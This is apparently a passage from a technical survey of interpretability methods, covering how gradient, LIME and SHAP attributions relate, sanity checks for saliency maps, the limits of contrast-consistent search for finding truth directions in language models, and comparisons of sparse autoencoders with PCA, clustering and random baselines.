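Here the Shapley value is the gradient times the feature's deviation from its mean. If people put an average of $80,000 into the first investment and $3,000 into the second, the Shapley values are $21,000 and −$20,000. The second is negative because this investor put in less than average.

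Independence matters if the missing features are sampled from their distribution given the known ones. Suppose the model is S = x₁ and x₂ is always a copy of x₁. Knowing x₂ then reveals x₁, so each feature receives half of the credit, even though x₂ has a weight of zero. If the missing features are instead sampled independently of the known ones, x₂ receives no credit, and the formula holds for any linear model.

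### LIME and local linear fits

LIME perturbs an input many times, records the model's output each time and fits a weighted linear regression to the results, whose coefficients are the explanation. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) derives these coefficients in closed form for linear models and finds that they are proportional to the gradient. However, poorly chosen settings can make LIME miss important features. A second paper, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), analyses the default version for data tables. This version gives no weight to features that a linear model doesn't use, but it produces misleading artefacts on models that split the input space into regions, as decision trees do.

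For text, LIME deletes random words, so its coefficients measure the effect of a word's presence. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) found that for a linear model, the coefficient is about 1.36 times the word's weight times its TF-IDF value, a frequency score that favors rare words. This is gradient × input, up to the constant. For images, LIME switches whole patches on and off, and *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) shows that for smooth models, a patch's coefficient is close to the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients.

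*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight explanation methods all fit a linear model to the network near one input. They differ only in which nearby inputs they use and how they measure error. SmoothGrad, for example, averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. An average minimises squared error, which is also why δ was the best fixed steering vector. SmoothGrad therefore gives the linear model whose slope has the least squared error against the gradients at those copies.

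The table compares six of the methods on the investment model, in thousands of dollars, and on a model that multiplies its two inputs. The reference value is zero.

| Method | Inputs it uses | 1.05x₁ + 10x₂ at (100, 1) | x₁x₂ at (3, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | x and its immediate surroundings | 1.05, 10 | 2, 3 |
| SmoothGrad | x plus random noise | 1.05, 10 | 2, 3 |
| Gradient × input | the end of the line from zero to x | 105, 10 | 6, 6 |
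| Integrated gradients | the whole line from zero to x | 105, 10 | 3, 3 |
| Occlusion | x with one feature set to zero | 105, 10 | 6, 6 |
| KernelSHAP | x with random sets of features at zero | 105, 10 | 3, 3 |

On the linear model, the methods return either the weights or the weights times the input. On the product, gradient × input and occlusion give each feature the whole output of 6, while integrated gradients and KernelSHAP split it equally between the features. A shared framework is therefore weaker than an exact reduction, because different settings of the framework can still produce different explanations of the same prediction.

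Han and colleagues also prove that no method is best for every neighbourhood. They tested this on a neural network that predicted life expectancy from 20 features of a country. When they zeroed the features that each method ranked lowest, the methods in the last four rows did best at identifying unimportant features. When they added random noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best, so a benchmark that deletes features favours methods that work by deleting them.

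### Guided backpropagation as image recovery

Plain gradient heatmaps of image networks look noisy, whereas guided backpropagation gives clean outlines of objects. It computes the gradient as usual, except that it sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, prove that in a convolutional network with random weights and many filters, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image, whichever class it is supposed to explain. A convolutional network takes the inner product of small filters with each patch of the image, and the ReLU keeps only the filters for which this is positive. The components of these filters perpendicular to the patch are random and average out, but the components along the patch are all positive, so the average filter points towards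 the patch. Guided backpropagation adds these filters with only positive weights, so their sum also points towards the patch, whereas the plain gradient uses weights of both signs, so the patch cancels and only noise remains.

Small filters are essential because high-dimensional averages need far more samples. A network without local filters gave a worse picture with 70,000 hidden units than a convolutional network did with 64 filters.

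The theorem applies to networks with random weights. The filters in a trained network respond to particular patterns, such as edges, so patches without those patterns disappear and the recovery is only partial. Nie and colleagues tested a trained network, VGG-16, by comparing the heatmaps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 photographs. The plain gradient changed much more between classes than guided backpropagation did. They also altered a picture of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient heatmap changed drastically, while the guided one stayed almost the same.

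### Randomising the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turned this kind of comparison into two general tests. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input, and compares the heatmaps before and after. The second trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorised them, then compares its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A method whose heatmaps barely change can't be showing what the network learned.

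The plain gradient passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which highlights regions using the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation and its combination with GradCAM both failed. Their heatmaps did not change no matter how many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised.

Gradient × input and integrated gradients both multiply by the input, so even random gradients leave a noisy copy of the picture. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of the network had random weights, and the heatmaps stayed similar to the originals when the comparison ignored signs. But when the comparison included signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

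Adebayo and colleagues also ran a standard edge detector, which uses no network. Its output looked strikingly similar to some of the heatmaps, especially those of guided backpropagation. They attributed part of the resemblance to convolution. In a network with one convolutional filter, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby ReLUs are active. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform region and changes at an edge, so edges stand out even if the filter is random.

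### Objections to the tests

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who had helped to invent integrated gradients, defended the method in *A Note about* against an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). The workshop paper had compared heatmaps from trained and randomised networks on handwritten digits. Nearly 80% of the pixels in these images are black, and with a black reference image they score zero in any network, which is enough to produce a high rank correlation between the heatmaps. Without these pixels, the correlation levelled off at about 0.4 when signs were ignored. Multiplying the same image by two unrelated random vectors gives a correlation of 0.42, so this remaining similarity came from the input. When signs were included, the correlation was zero. This is good evidence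 that integrated gradients depends on the network's weights, but it also confirms that a heatmap without signs can show mostly the image.

The choice of images can also bias the test. In a picture with a single centred digit, both a trained and a random network may highlight the digit, which is correct for the trained network. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore designed tasks in which only part of the image mattered. One task placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. In their examples, guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for a random one. So guided backpropagation can reflect training, which fits Nie and colleagues' finding that trained filters remove some patches. This doesn't establish that the method can show why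 a network chose one class over another.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the tests to rank heatmap methods. The usual score is higher the more a heatmap changes after randomisation, so pure noise scores best. But a faithful heatmap should keep some of its structure when the upper layers are randomised, because the lower layers are still intact and connections that skip a randomised layer still carry their original signal.

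They also measured how quickly the network's score fell when they blurred the regions that each heatmap rated highest. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did substantially better than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients. This may be because blurring strong outlines hurts almost any image classifier, so a method can do well on this test without revealing much about the particular network. Binder and colleagues accept that a heatmap should change when the weights do, but recommend using the randomisation test only as a pass-or-fail check.

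### Where attribution stands now

Researchers still use both the heatmaps and the tests. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the weight-randomisation test to a new image model's heatmaps, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparisons with randomised networks for interpretability methods in general. Günther and colleagues count SHAP and gradient explanations among the most popular methods for tabular data.

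Günther and colleagues also ask what someone who doesn't already know the model can learn from such an explanation. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions the model could still be. If the model could be any differentiable function, its gradient at one point is uninformative, because functions with the same value and slope there can do almost anything elsewhere. SHAP values are also uninformative if the model could be any decision tree. Explanations become informative with extra guarantees, such as that the gradient is small and changes slowly, that the tree is shallow, or that the same explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood. These results depend on how little the recipient knows beforehand, so they don't show that a gradient is useless to a developer who can compute it at thousands of inputs.

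The exact identities are less useful for language models because attention, which combines information from different tokens in a transformer, multiplies values by weights that also depend on the input. As in the product example, methods that agree on a linear model can then disagree. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) derived gradient and LIME explanations for a model with one attention layer. The two explanations share a leading term, proportional to the attention a token receives times the effect of its value on the output, but are otherwise quite different.

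## Does contrast-consistent search find more than a principal component?

On most datasets, contrast-consistent search (CCS) is about as accurate as the first principal component of the differences between contrast pairs. On a few, the first component does little better than chance, while CCS is right more than 90% of the time. An eigenvalue calculation that measures how the two members of a pair vary together recovers most of this advantage. CCS was designed to find what a language model represents as true, but none of these methods is specific to truth.

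### How CCS works

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wanted to find out what a model treats as true without relying on its output, which may repeat common misconceptions, or on human labels, since people may not know the right answers. They argued that truth has logical properties that few other features in a model are likely to share. For example, a statement and its negation can't both be true.

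CCS has five steps:

1. Turn each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both texts through the model and record the activation at the last token of each.
3. Subtract the mean of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and the mean of all the "No" activations from each "No" activation. The results are h⁺ and h⁻.
4. Train a linear probe p(h) = σ(θᵀh + b), which gives the probability that a text is true, to minimise a loss that uses no labels.
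5. Average p(h⁺) and 1 − p(h⁻), and answer "yes" if the result is above 0.5.

The third step is necessary because the most obvious difference between the two texts is the word at the end. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities for the two texts, the loss for one pair is

L = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term, the consistency loss, is small when the two probabilities add up to about one. It is therefore zero for a probe that gives every text a probability of 0.5. The second term, the confidence loss, is small only when one of the probabilities is near zero, so it adds 0.25 for that probe. For p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and the averaged probability of "yes" is 0.85.

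The loss doesn't determine which of the two groups of answers is true. Burns and colleagues picked the assignment with the higher accuracy, which requires labels, but they also described how to identify the true group without labels in principle. If two statements fall into opposite groups, one of them is false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) on six models and ten datasets. CCS answered 71.2% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. These averages leave out one model, T0, because its training data included most of the datasets. A probe trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% on the other tasks, which suggests that it had not just picked up a quirk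 of one dataset.

Another test placed absurd answers before each question, such as a claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Correct answers in the same position had a similar effect on the models, so the unusual prompt may have confused them, and the result may not show that CCS reads knowledge the model fails to express.

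### The simple alternative

The same paper describes a much simpler method, CRC-TPC (contrastive representation clustering, top principal component). It computes the difference d = h⁺ − h⁻ for each pair, finds the first principal component of these differences, and classifies each question by the sign of d's projection onto that component. It uses no loss function based on logic.

Centring can remove the concept itself from contrast pairs, as an earlier section explained, but it doesn't do so here because every pair runs from "No" to "Yes", and "Yes" is the right answer to only some of the questions. Suppose the difference before centring is a + t when "Yes" is right and a − t when "No" is right, where a is the effect of the answer word and t is the effect of truth. If "Yes" is right for a share π of the questions, centring removes a and leaves a variance along t of

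4π(1 − π)‖t‖²

All of ‖t‖² remains when the answers are balanced, 36% when 90% of them are "Yes", and only 4% when 99% are. CCS uses the same centring, so it has the same weakness. Burns and colleagues used only balanced datasets, and *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* shows that imbalance can make the method fail. Balancing the data requires knowing the answers, at least roughly, so the original results are not purely unsupervised.

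CRC-TPC averaged 70.1% accuracy, only 1.1 percentage points below CCS. It did better than CCS on one of the five models in the average and worse on the other four. The gap was much larger on T0, where CRC-TPC reached 65.3% and CCS reached 77.6%. But a second simple method, which finds a direction that splits the differences into two tight clusters, reached 79.0% on T0, so a logical loss was unnecessary even there.

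In 2023, Scott Emmons pointed out that the principal component method (CRC-TPC) was 97% to 98% as effective as CCS in the original experiments, according to *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023). This suggests that much of CCS's performance comes from the contrast pairs. The ratio slightly overstates how close CRC-TPC comes to CCS, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. Measured from that baseline, CRC-TPC achieves about 95% of CCS's gain.

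The similarity has a mathematical explanation. If s⁺ and s⁻ are the scores of the two texts along some direction, PCA on the differences maximises

Var(s⁺ − s⁻) = Var(s⁺) + Var(s⁻) − 2Cov(s⁺, s⁻)

The two variances are large when the scores are far from zero, which is similar to what the confidence loss rewards. The last term is large when one text scores high and the other low, and EleutherAI interprets it as encouraging consistency between a statement and its negation. PCA therefore includes rough versions of both parts of the CCS loss.

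*Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) gives further evidence that the exact loss matters little. It replaces the CCS loss with one based on the midpoint of each pair and the displacement between its members, and the resulting directions had high cosine similarity to those of CCS. Other losses were comparable to CCS only in accuracy, and their directions were quite different. The researchers also used labels to choose a setting of the replacement loss.

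### Arbitrary features satisfy the loss

Farquhar and colleagues prove that the CCS loss can't single out truth. Take any yes-or-no property g of the questions, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Define a probe that outputs g for the "Yes" text and 1 − g for the "No" text. The two probabilities are then 1 and 0, or 0 and 1. They add up to one and the smaller is zero, so both parts of the loss are zero. The averaged prediction is

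½[g + 1 − (1 − g)] = g

This probe has the lowest possible loss, yet it answers every question according to the number of letters.

Farquhar and colleagues' second theorem covers imperfect probes. Wherever a probe's answer differs from g, they replace p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻. This reverses the sign of p⁺ + p⁻ − 1 but leaves its square unchanged. The confidence loss also stays the same, provided it treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike. The original confidence loss treats them differently, so a probe that gives every text the same probability has the lowest loss at 0.4 instead of 0.5. They corrected this for the theorem and their experiments.

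The theorems don't show that a linear probe can express such a rule or that training would find it. But a linear probe with far fewer examples than entries can usually fit almost any pattern of answers, as with the small training sets in an earlier section. Most of these patterns would fail on new questions. Which pattern CCS finds, and whether it generalises, depends on what the model represents and how prominently.

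### Planting a distractor

Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding an irrelevant feature to a dataset of film reviews, which the model had to classify as positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest, using the same word for both texts in a pair. Their main model was Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters.

On the original prompts, CCS, PCA and k-means clustering all classified the reviews well. With the extra words, their accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. PCA and k-means separated the banana prompts from the shed prompts instead, and so did a substantial number of the 50 CCS runs, which differed only in their random starting points.

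It's surprising that this is possible, because both texts in a pair end with the same word. A direction for "Banana" would give them the same score, which the consistency loss penalises, and the word's contribution would cancel when PCA subtracts one activation from the other. The probe needs a direction for the exclusive or (XOR) of the two words, which gives high scores to "positive" plus "Banana" and "negative" plus "Shed", and low scores to the other two combinations.

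*What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, an Alignment Forum post, found that models do represent such useless combinations, although it set out to show that they don't. The experiment used statements about the locations of cities, with and without the word "not", and put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. In a Llama model with 13 billion parameters, linear probes could detect the XOR of "Alice" and "not". Centring the negated and unnegated statements separately made "not" itself undetectable, but the probes could still detect the XOR. The XOR had less variance than either of its parts. In the banana experiment, though, the corresponding combination may be the most prominent feature left, because centring removes the answer word and subtraction removes "Banana".

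Truth is also an XOR in these datasets, since "the sentiment of this review is positive" is true when the label matches the review. The post points out that combining two word-level features, such as "great" in the review and "positive" in the label, could therefore predict the right answer well. So even high accuracy doesn't establish that CCS has found a general representation of truth.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested a more realistic distractor, the opinion of a fictional expert named Alice. Each prompt gave her opinion of the review, which was randomly set to positive or negative. CCS, PCA and k-means all predicted her opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. They caution that the methods may not have detected an opinion, because a feature that tracks whether the word in Alice's sentence matches the final label would give the same result.

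In another experiment, Alice gave no opinion on the question itself, but earlier examples showed that she always answered wrongly about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS runs matched her wrong answers about companies, while the simpler methods, PCA and k-means, still mostly gave the right ones.

The distractors didn't always work. An instruction-trained version of T5 was less affected by "Banana" and "Shed", and Alice's opinion dominated only after five sentences about her view. On a topic-classification dataset, PCA and k-means still found the right answer in Chinchilla because the answer was more prominent than the extra word. This fits the claim that unsupervised methods find the most prominent contrast in the data, which is sometimes the correct answer.

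Ordinary changes in wording also affected the results. On questions that invite common misconceptions, the methods, especially PCA and k-means, worked better on Chinchilla's activations when the prompt included an instruction to interpret each question literally. Someone without labels wouldn't know which prompt to use.

### Why the confidence loss matters more

Schouten and Bloem tested each part of the CCS loss separately on a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. On five datasets where CCS works well, average accuracy was 87% to 100% with the full loss, 81% to 100% with only the confidence loss, and 60% to 70% with only the consistency loss.

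One possible explanation is that the consistency loss alone lets the probe assign everything a probability of 0.5. Schouten and Bloem prevented this by fixing the length of the weight vector and excluding directions along which the training data don't vary. Accuracy with the consistency loss alone was still only 58% to 74%, so the confidence loss must do more than prevent this outcome.

Contrast-consistent search favours directions with high variance. Suppose one entry of the activation is 1 for true texts and −1 for false ones, and another is 3 or −3 depending on a planted distractor, with opposite signs for the two texts in each pair. Both entries are perfectly consistent. With a weight of 1 on the truth entry, the smaller probability is 0.27 and the confidence loss is 0.07. The same weight on the distractor gives a probability of 0.05 and a loss of 0.002. Both losses approach zero as the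 weights grow, but gradient descent from small weights reduces the distractor's loss sooner.

The directions that Schouten and Bloem found fit this explanation. On film reviews, probes trained with only the confidence loss had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with the first principal component of the activations. Probes trained with only the consistency loss were nearly orthogonal to the main directions of variation. Activations hardly vary along these probes' directions, so the two scores add up to nearly zero whether or not the directions represent anything.

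The consistency loss still helps. On film reviews, adding it to the confidence loss raised average accuracy from 81% to 87% and almost eliminated the variation between runs. According to Schouten and Bloem, the important property is relative consistency, meaning that the scores in a pair should cancel more than the overall variation along that direction would suggest.

### An eigenvalue problem instead of a loss

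Relative consistency has a closed-form solution. Define two matrices from the centred activations:

V = average of h⁺h⁺ᵀ + h⁻h⁻ᵀ

C = average of h⁺h⁻ᵀ + h⁻h⁺ᵀ

V measures how much the activations vary, and C measures how the two members of a pair vary together. Along a unit vector u, the sum of the two scores has variance uᵀ(V + C)u and their difference has variance uᵀ(V − C)u. Three methods follow from these matrices:

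- CRC-TPC maximises uᵀ(V − C)u.
- Difference-relative contrast (DRC) minimises the variance of the sum minus the total variance, which is uᵀCu.
- Ratio-relative contrast (RRC) minimises the variance of the sum divided by the total variance, which is equivalent to minimising uᵀCu / uᵀVu.

DRC is therefore CRC-TPC without the term that directly rewards variance. RRC also divides by that variance, so it is DRC on whitened activations. Schouten and Bloem show that starting from the differences instead of the sums gives the same DRC and RRC directions.

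An invented example shows how the methods can disagree. The activations have three uncorrelated entries, and each method chooses the entry with the highest value in its column.

| Entry | Variance | Correlation within pairs | CRC-TPC: V − C | DRC: −C | RRC: −C/V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 4 | −1 | 16 | 8 | 1 |
| Unrelated feature | 10 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Weakly opposed feature | 100 | −0.2 | 240 | 40 | 0.2 |

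With only the first two entries, CRC-TPC picks the unrelated feature because it has more variance, while DRC and RRC pick truth. Adding the third entry makes DRC fail too, because a weak negative correlation multiplied by a very large variance outweighs a perfect negative correlation multiplied by a smaller variance.

The results on real activations depend on the token. Schouten and Bloem took activations either at the answer or at the period after it. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the CCS figures are medians over 30 random starts.

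| Dataset | CCS, answer | CRC-TPC, answer | DRC, answer | CCS, period | CRC-TPC, period | DRC, period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 | 100 | 100 | 92 | 56 | 93 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 | 98 | 98 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| City locations | 99 | 99 | 99 | 98 | 51 | 99 |
| Amazon reviews | 94 | 94 | 94 | 93 | 53 | 93 |
| IMDb film reviews | 87 | 87 | 87 | 88 | 87 | 89 |
| ent_bank | 86 | 82 | 84 | 93 | 86 | 89 |
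| SNLI | 86 | 77 | 82 | 85 | 81 | 87 |
| COPA | 55 | 54 | 53 | 47 | 49 | 48 |
| RTE | 50 | 49 | 50 | 57 | 58 | 58 |

At the answer token, CRC-TPC is within one point of CCS on seven of the nine datasets, so testing only there could make CCS look equivalent to PCA. At the period, CRC-TPC falls to between 51% and 56% on three datasets where CCS scores between 92% and 98%. This is probably because the truth of the answer is the largest source of variation in the differences at the answer token, but another source can be larger one token later.

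In these three cases, truth is still close to a principal component of the differences, but not the first one. The fourth component classifies the comparisons with 94% accuracy, and the second reaches 97% on city locations and 92% on Amazon reviews. But a researcher using PCA without labels would have no reason to prefer these components over the first, and so would choose the wrong one. CCS and DRC find the right direction because they use the relationship between the scores in a pair.

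DRC is within two points of the CCS median in most cases, and the largest gap is four points. RRC gives similar results to DRC except at the answer token on SNLI, where it reaches only 73%. The median doesn't show how much CCS depends on its random start, which the first section described for SNLI. On ent_bank at the period, the CCS median is 93%, but the worst of the 30 starts gave 48%. DRC gives 89% every time.

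The eigenvalues can also show when a dataset contains more than one contrast. If the pairs isolate a single feature, the first eigenvalue should be much larger than the rest. This was true for Amazon reviews, but two eigenvalues stood out for COPA, a set of questions about everyday causes and effects. Schouten and Bloem read the COPA examples with the most extreme scores along the first direction, which seemed to track whether an answer described something good or bad. The second direction predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best CCS run at 68%. They needed labels to measure this accuracy, but the eigenvalues had already suggested that one direction wasn't enough.

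### What CCS detects

CCS detects a feature that takes opposite values in the two texts of a pair and accounts for much of the variation between them. Truth can be that feature, but researchers have since found many cases where it isn't. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tested CCS, PCA and several other methods on Llama 3.1 models. Most of the methods classified political statements by their political leaning, even though the prompt asked about truth. When the data mixed maths solutions with political opinions, some unsupervised methods learned to distinguish maths from politics.

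Better normalisation may help with some distractors. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) groups the activations into clusters and normalises each cluster separately, which improved both CCS and CRC-TPC in several settings. If the clusters match the banana and shed prompts, for instance, centring each one separately removes the combination of the extra word and the answer. But if the clusters matched the questions with "Yes" and "No" answers, centring would remove truth.

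Burns's larger argument doesn't depend on this particular loss. In *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, he argues that unsupervised methods scale better than supervised ones and might recover beliefs that go beyond human knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues report that he also suggested only a few features would behave like truth, so researchers could list them and work out which one represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect far more candidates, because predicting internet text requires a model to represent what many groups and characters believe. Their experiments don't settle this, since simple word matching could explain the clearest result about Alice.

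CCS is no longer the most accurate unsupervised method. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), which Burns co-wrote, introduced an alternative that scored 77% on checking maths solutions and 91% on common misconceptions. CCS scored 67% and 63%, even with the best layer and the better of the two possible assignments of true and false. But a higher score on labelled benchmarks doesn't solve the problem of choosing between truth and a similar feature. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) warns that such a method could fail unnoticed where no one has the right answers.

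Defenders of CCS can still point to the period-token results, where CCS found truth without labels and the first principal component did not. Schouten and Bloem also see it as an advantage that the method isn't specific to truth, because the same approach works for any binary feature for which someone can write good contrast pairs. They applied DRC to statements about cities that varied in both truth and negation. Of the first three directions, one separated true statements from false ones, one separated statements by whether they would be true without "not", and one separated negated statements from the rest.

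## Do sparse autoencoders beat clustering, mean differences and random directions?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) reconstruct activations much more accurately than the same number of principal components. But simpler methods have mostly matched or beaten SAEs at detecting concepts and steering models, and SAEs with partly random components have scored close to fully trained ones on several standard metrics. Similar performance doesn't make these methods equivalent, since an SAE reduces exactly to PCA or clustering only at extreme settings.

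### How a sparse autoencoder works

Contrast-consistent search needs no labels, but someone still has to choose a concept and write contrast pairs for it. An SAE needs only a large collection of activations, and no one has to choose the concepts in advance. It is meant to split each activation into a few parts that people can understand. This relies on the superposition hypothesis, which says that a network can represent more concepts than its activations have entries by giving each concept a direction and using only a few directions at a time.

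An SAE has two layers. The encoder turns an activation h into a longer vector z, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation of h:

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function f, such as a ReLU, sets many entries of z to zero. Each entry of z is called an SAE feature. Its row of W_enc determines when it is active, and its column of W_dec is the direction it adds to the rebuilt activation. In the standard version, training minimises

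‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |z_m|)

where m is the number of features. The squared error rewards accurate rebuilding, and the penalty rewards sparsity.

Suppose h is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild h exactly as 3 times (1, 0) plus 4 times (0, 1), for a penalty of 7λ, or as 5 times (0.6, 0.8), for a penalty of 5λ. Training therefore favours the single feature. But two copies of (0.6, 0.8) with values of 2 and 3 would also give a penalty of 5λ, so the loss doesn't always determine a unique dictionary.

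Newer designs limit the number of active features more directly. TopK keeps the k largest entries of z for each token, BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature.

Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), first released in 2024, applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers still train SAEs of this kind, as in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

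*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels. It also applies Haufe and colleagues' distinction between filters and patterns, originally drawn for brain recordings. An encoder row is a filter, like a probe's weights, while a decoder column is closer to an activation pattern, which for a labelled concept is the mean difference δ. Probes and mean differences are therefore natural baselines for an SAE.

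### Where an SAE becomes PCA or clustering

Suppose an autoencoder has no nonlinearity, no sparsity penalty and only k hidden entries, fewer than the activation has. Apart from a constant, the rebuilt activation lies in the subspace spanned by the k decoder columns. The closest point in a subspace is the projection onto it, so the lowest possible error is the total variance minus the variance inside the subspace. The best subspace therefore contains the most variance, and the first k principal components span it. Baldi and Hornik proved this in 1989, and also showed that the loss has no local minima worse than the global one.

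In the two-entry example from earlier sections, an autoencoder like this with one hidden entry would find the first component of all the data. That component is 29 degrees from δ and keeps 81% of the variance.

The reduction applies to the subspace but not to the individual directions. For any invertible matrix M, replacing W_dec by W_dec M and W_enc by M⁻¹W_enc leaves the output unchanged. The decoder columns can therefore be any k vectors that span the subspace, so a researcher who interprets them one at a time could be interpreting arbitrary results of training.

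A linear autoencoder can copy its input if it has at least as many hidden units as the activation has entries. Adding a ReLU doesn't prevent this if the dictionary is twice as large as the activation, because h = ReLU(h) − ReLU(−h). In a large dictionary, only the sparsity constraint forces an SAE to find structure.

An SAE becomes a form of clustering if only one feature can be active at a time. If that feature's value also had to be 1, the output would always be one of m fixed vectors. The error would be lowest when each activation was assigned to its nearest vector and each vector was the mean of the activations assigned to it, which is the k-means solution. In a real SAE the feature's value can vary, so limiting it to one active feature groups activations by their direction from b_dec. The best direction for each group is its first uncentred principal component, measured from b_dec.

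In this limit, an SAE can recover the mean difference. Suppose it has two features, the data contain two classes of equal size, and b_dec is midway between the class means, so that the means are at ½δ and −½δ from b_dec. If the classes are compact compared with the distance between them, each feature represents one class, and the features' directions are close to δ and −δ. The SAE needs no labels, but it finds the mean difference for a concept only if that concept is the most prominent division in the data.

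*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders in a way that is fairly close to clustering. It sorts the sentences in a model's reasoning with dictionaries of only 5 to 50 features, even though the activations can have 1,536 dimensions, and describes the result as effectively subspace clustering.

Most SAEs are far from both limits. One dictionary that Korznikov and colleagues trained had 73,728 features for activations with 2,304 entries, and between 80 and 320 features were active at a time. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) confirms that such SAEs are not just PCA. It compared SAEs and PCA with 64 coefficients per token, not counting the first principal component. On the language model Gemma-2-2B, the SAE left 21% of the variance unexplained, while PCA left 52% with a fixed set of components and 43% with each token's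 64 largest coefficients. The ranking of the three methods was the same in all nine models.

Part of this advantage comes from having more directions to choose from. An SAE can pick its 64 from a dictionary that has many more directions than the activation has dimensions, while PCA has at most one component per dimension. Lower error therefore shows that the SAE describes the activations more compactly, but not that the model uses the SAE's features.

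### A test with known answers

Nobody knows the correct features for a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation by adding about 20 of them with random strengths. They then trained four SAE designs with the correct dictionary size and average number of active features.

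In the easier setting, where all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones) recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For example, only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a BatchTopK feature with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

In the harder setting, the most common directions appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000, which is closer to the uneven frequencies in real models. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

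A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations accurately without finding the right directions because its dictionary is so large. With 32 times as many directions as dimensions, many different combinations of 20 vectors come close to the same activation. Rare directions also have little effect on the average error, so minimizing that error gives the autoencoder little incentive to learn them.

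Korznikov and colleagues think that TopK did better because its strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. It also did best on a separate benchmark with correlated features. With 20 active features, the average cosine between a true direction and its closest match was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.44 for the other designs. But on real activations, the gap between the trained and partly random versions was about the same for TopK as for the other designs. TopK's success may therefore depend on the artificial data, which really are sums of a few fixed directions.

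### Dictionaries with random parts

For their experiments on real activations, Korznikov and colleagues restricted what an SAE could learn. They used two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B, with three kinds of baseline:

- A *frozen decoder* has random directions that never change. Only the encoder and the biases learn.
- A *soft-frozen decoder* starts from random directions, and each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so it can turn by up to 37 degrees.
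- A *frozen encoder* has random encoder rows. The directions and the activation thresholds can still learn.

The interpretability evaluation used GPT-4o-mini to write a short description of each feature from the texts that activate it most. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini then used the description to predict which of 100 new texts would activate the feature. Half of the texts did, so guessing would score 0.5.

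Sparse probing involved training a linear probe on the feature whose average value differed most between examples with and without a concept. As before, random guessing scores 0.5.

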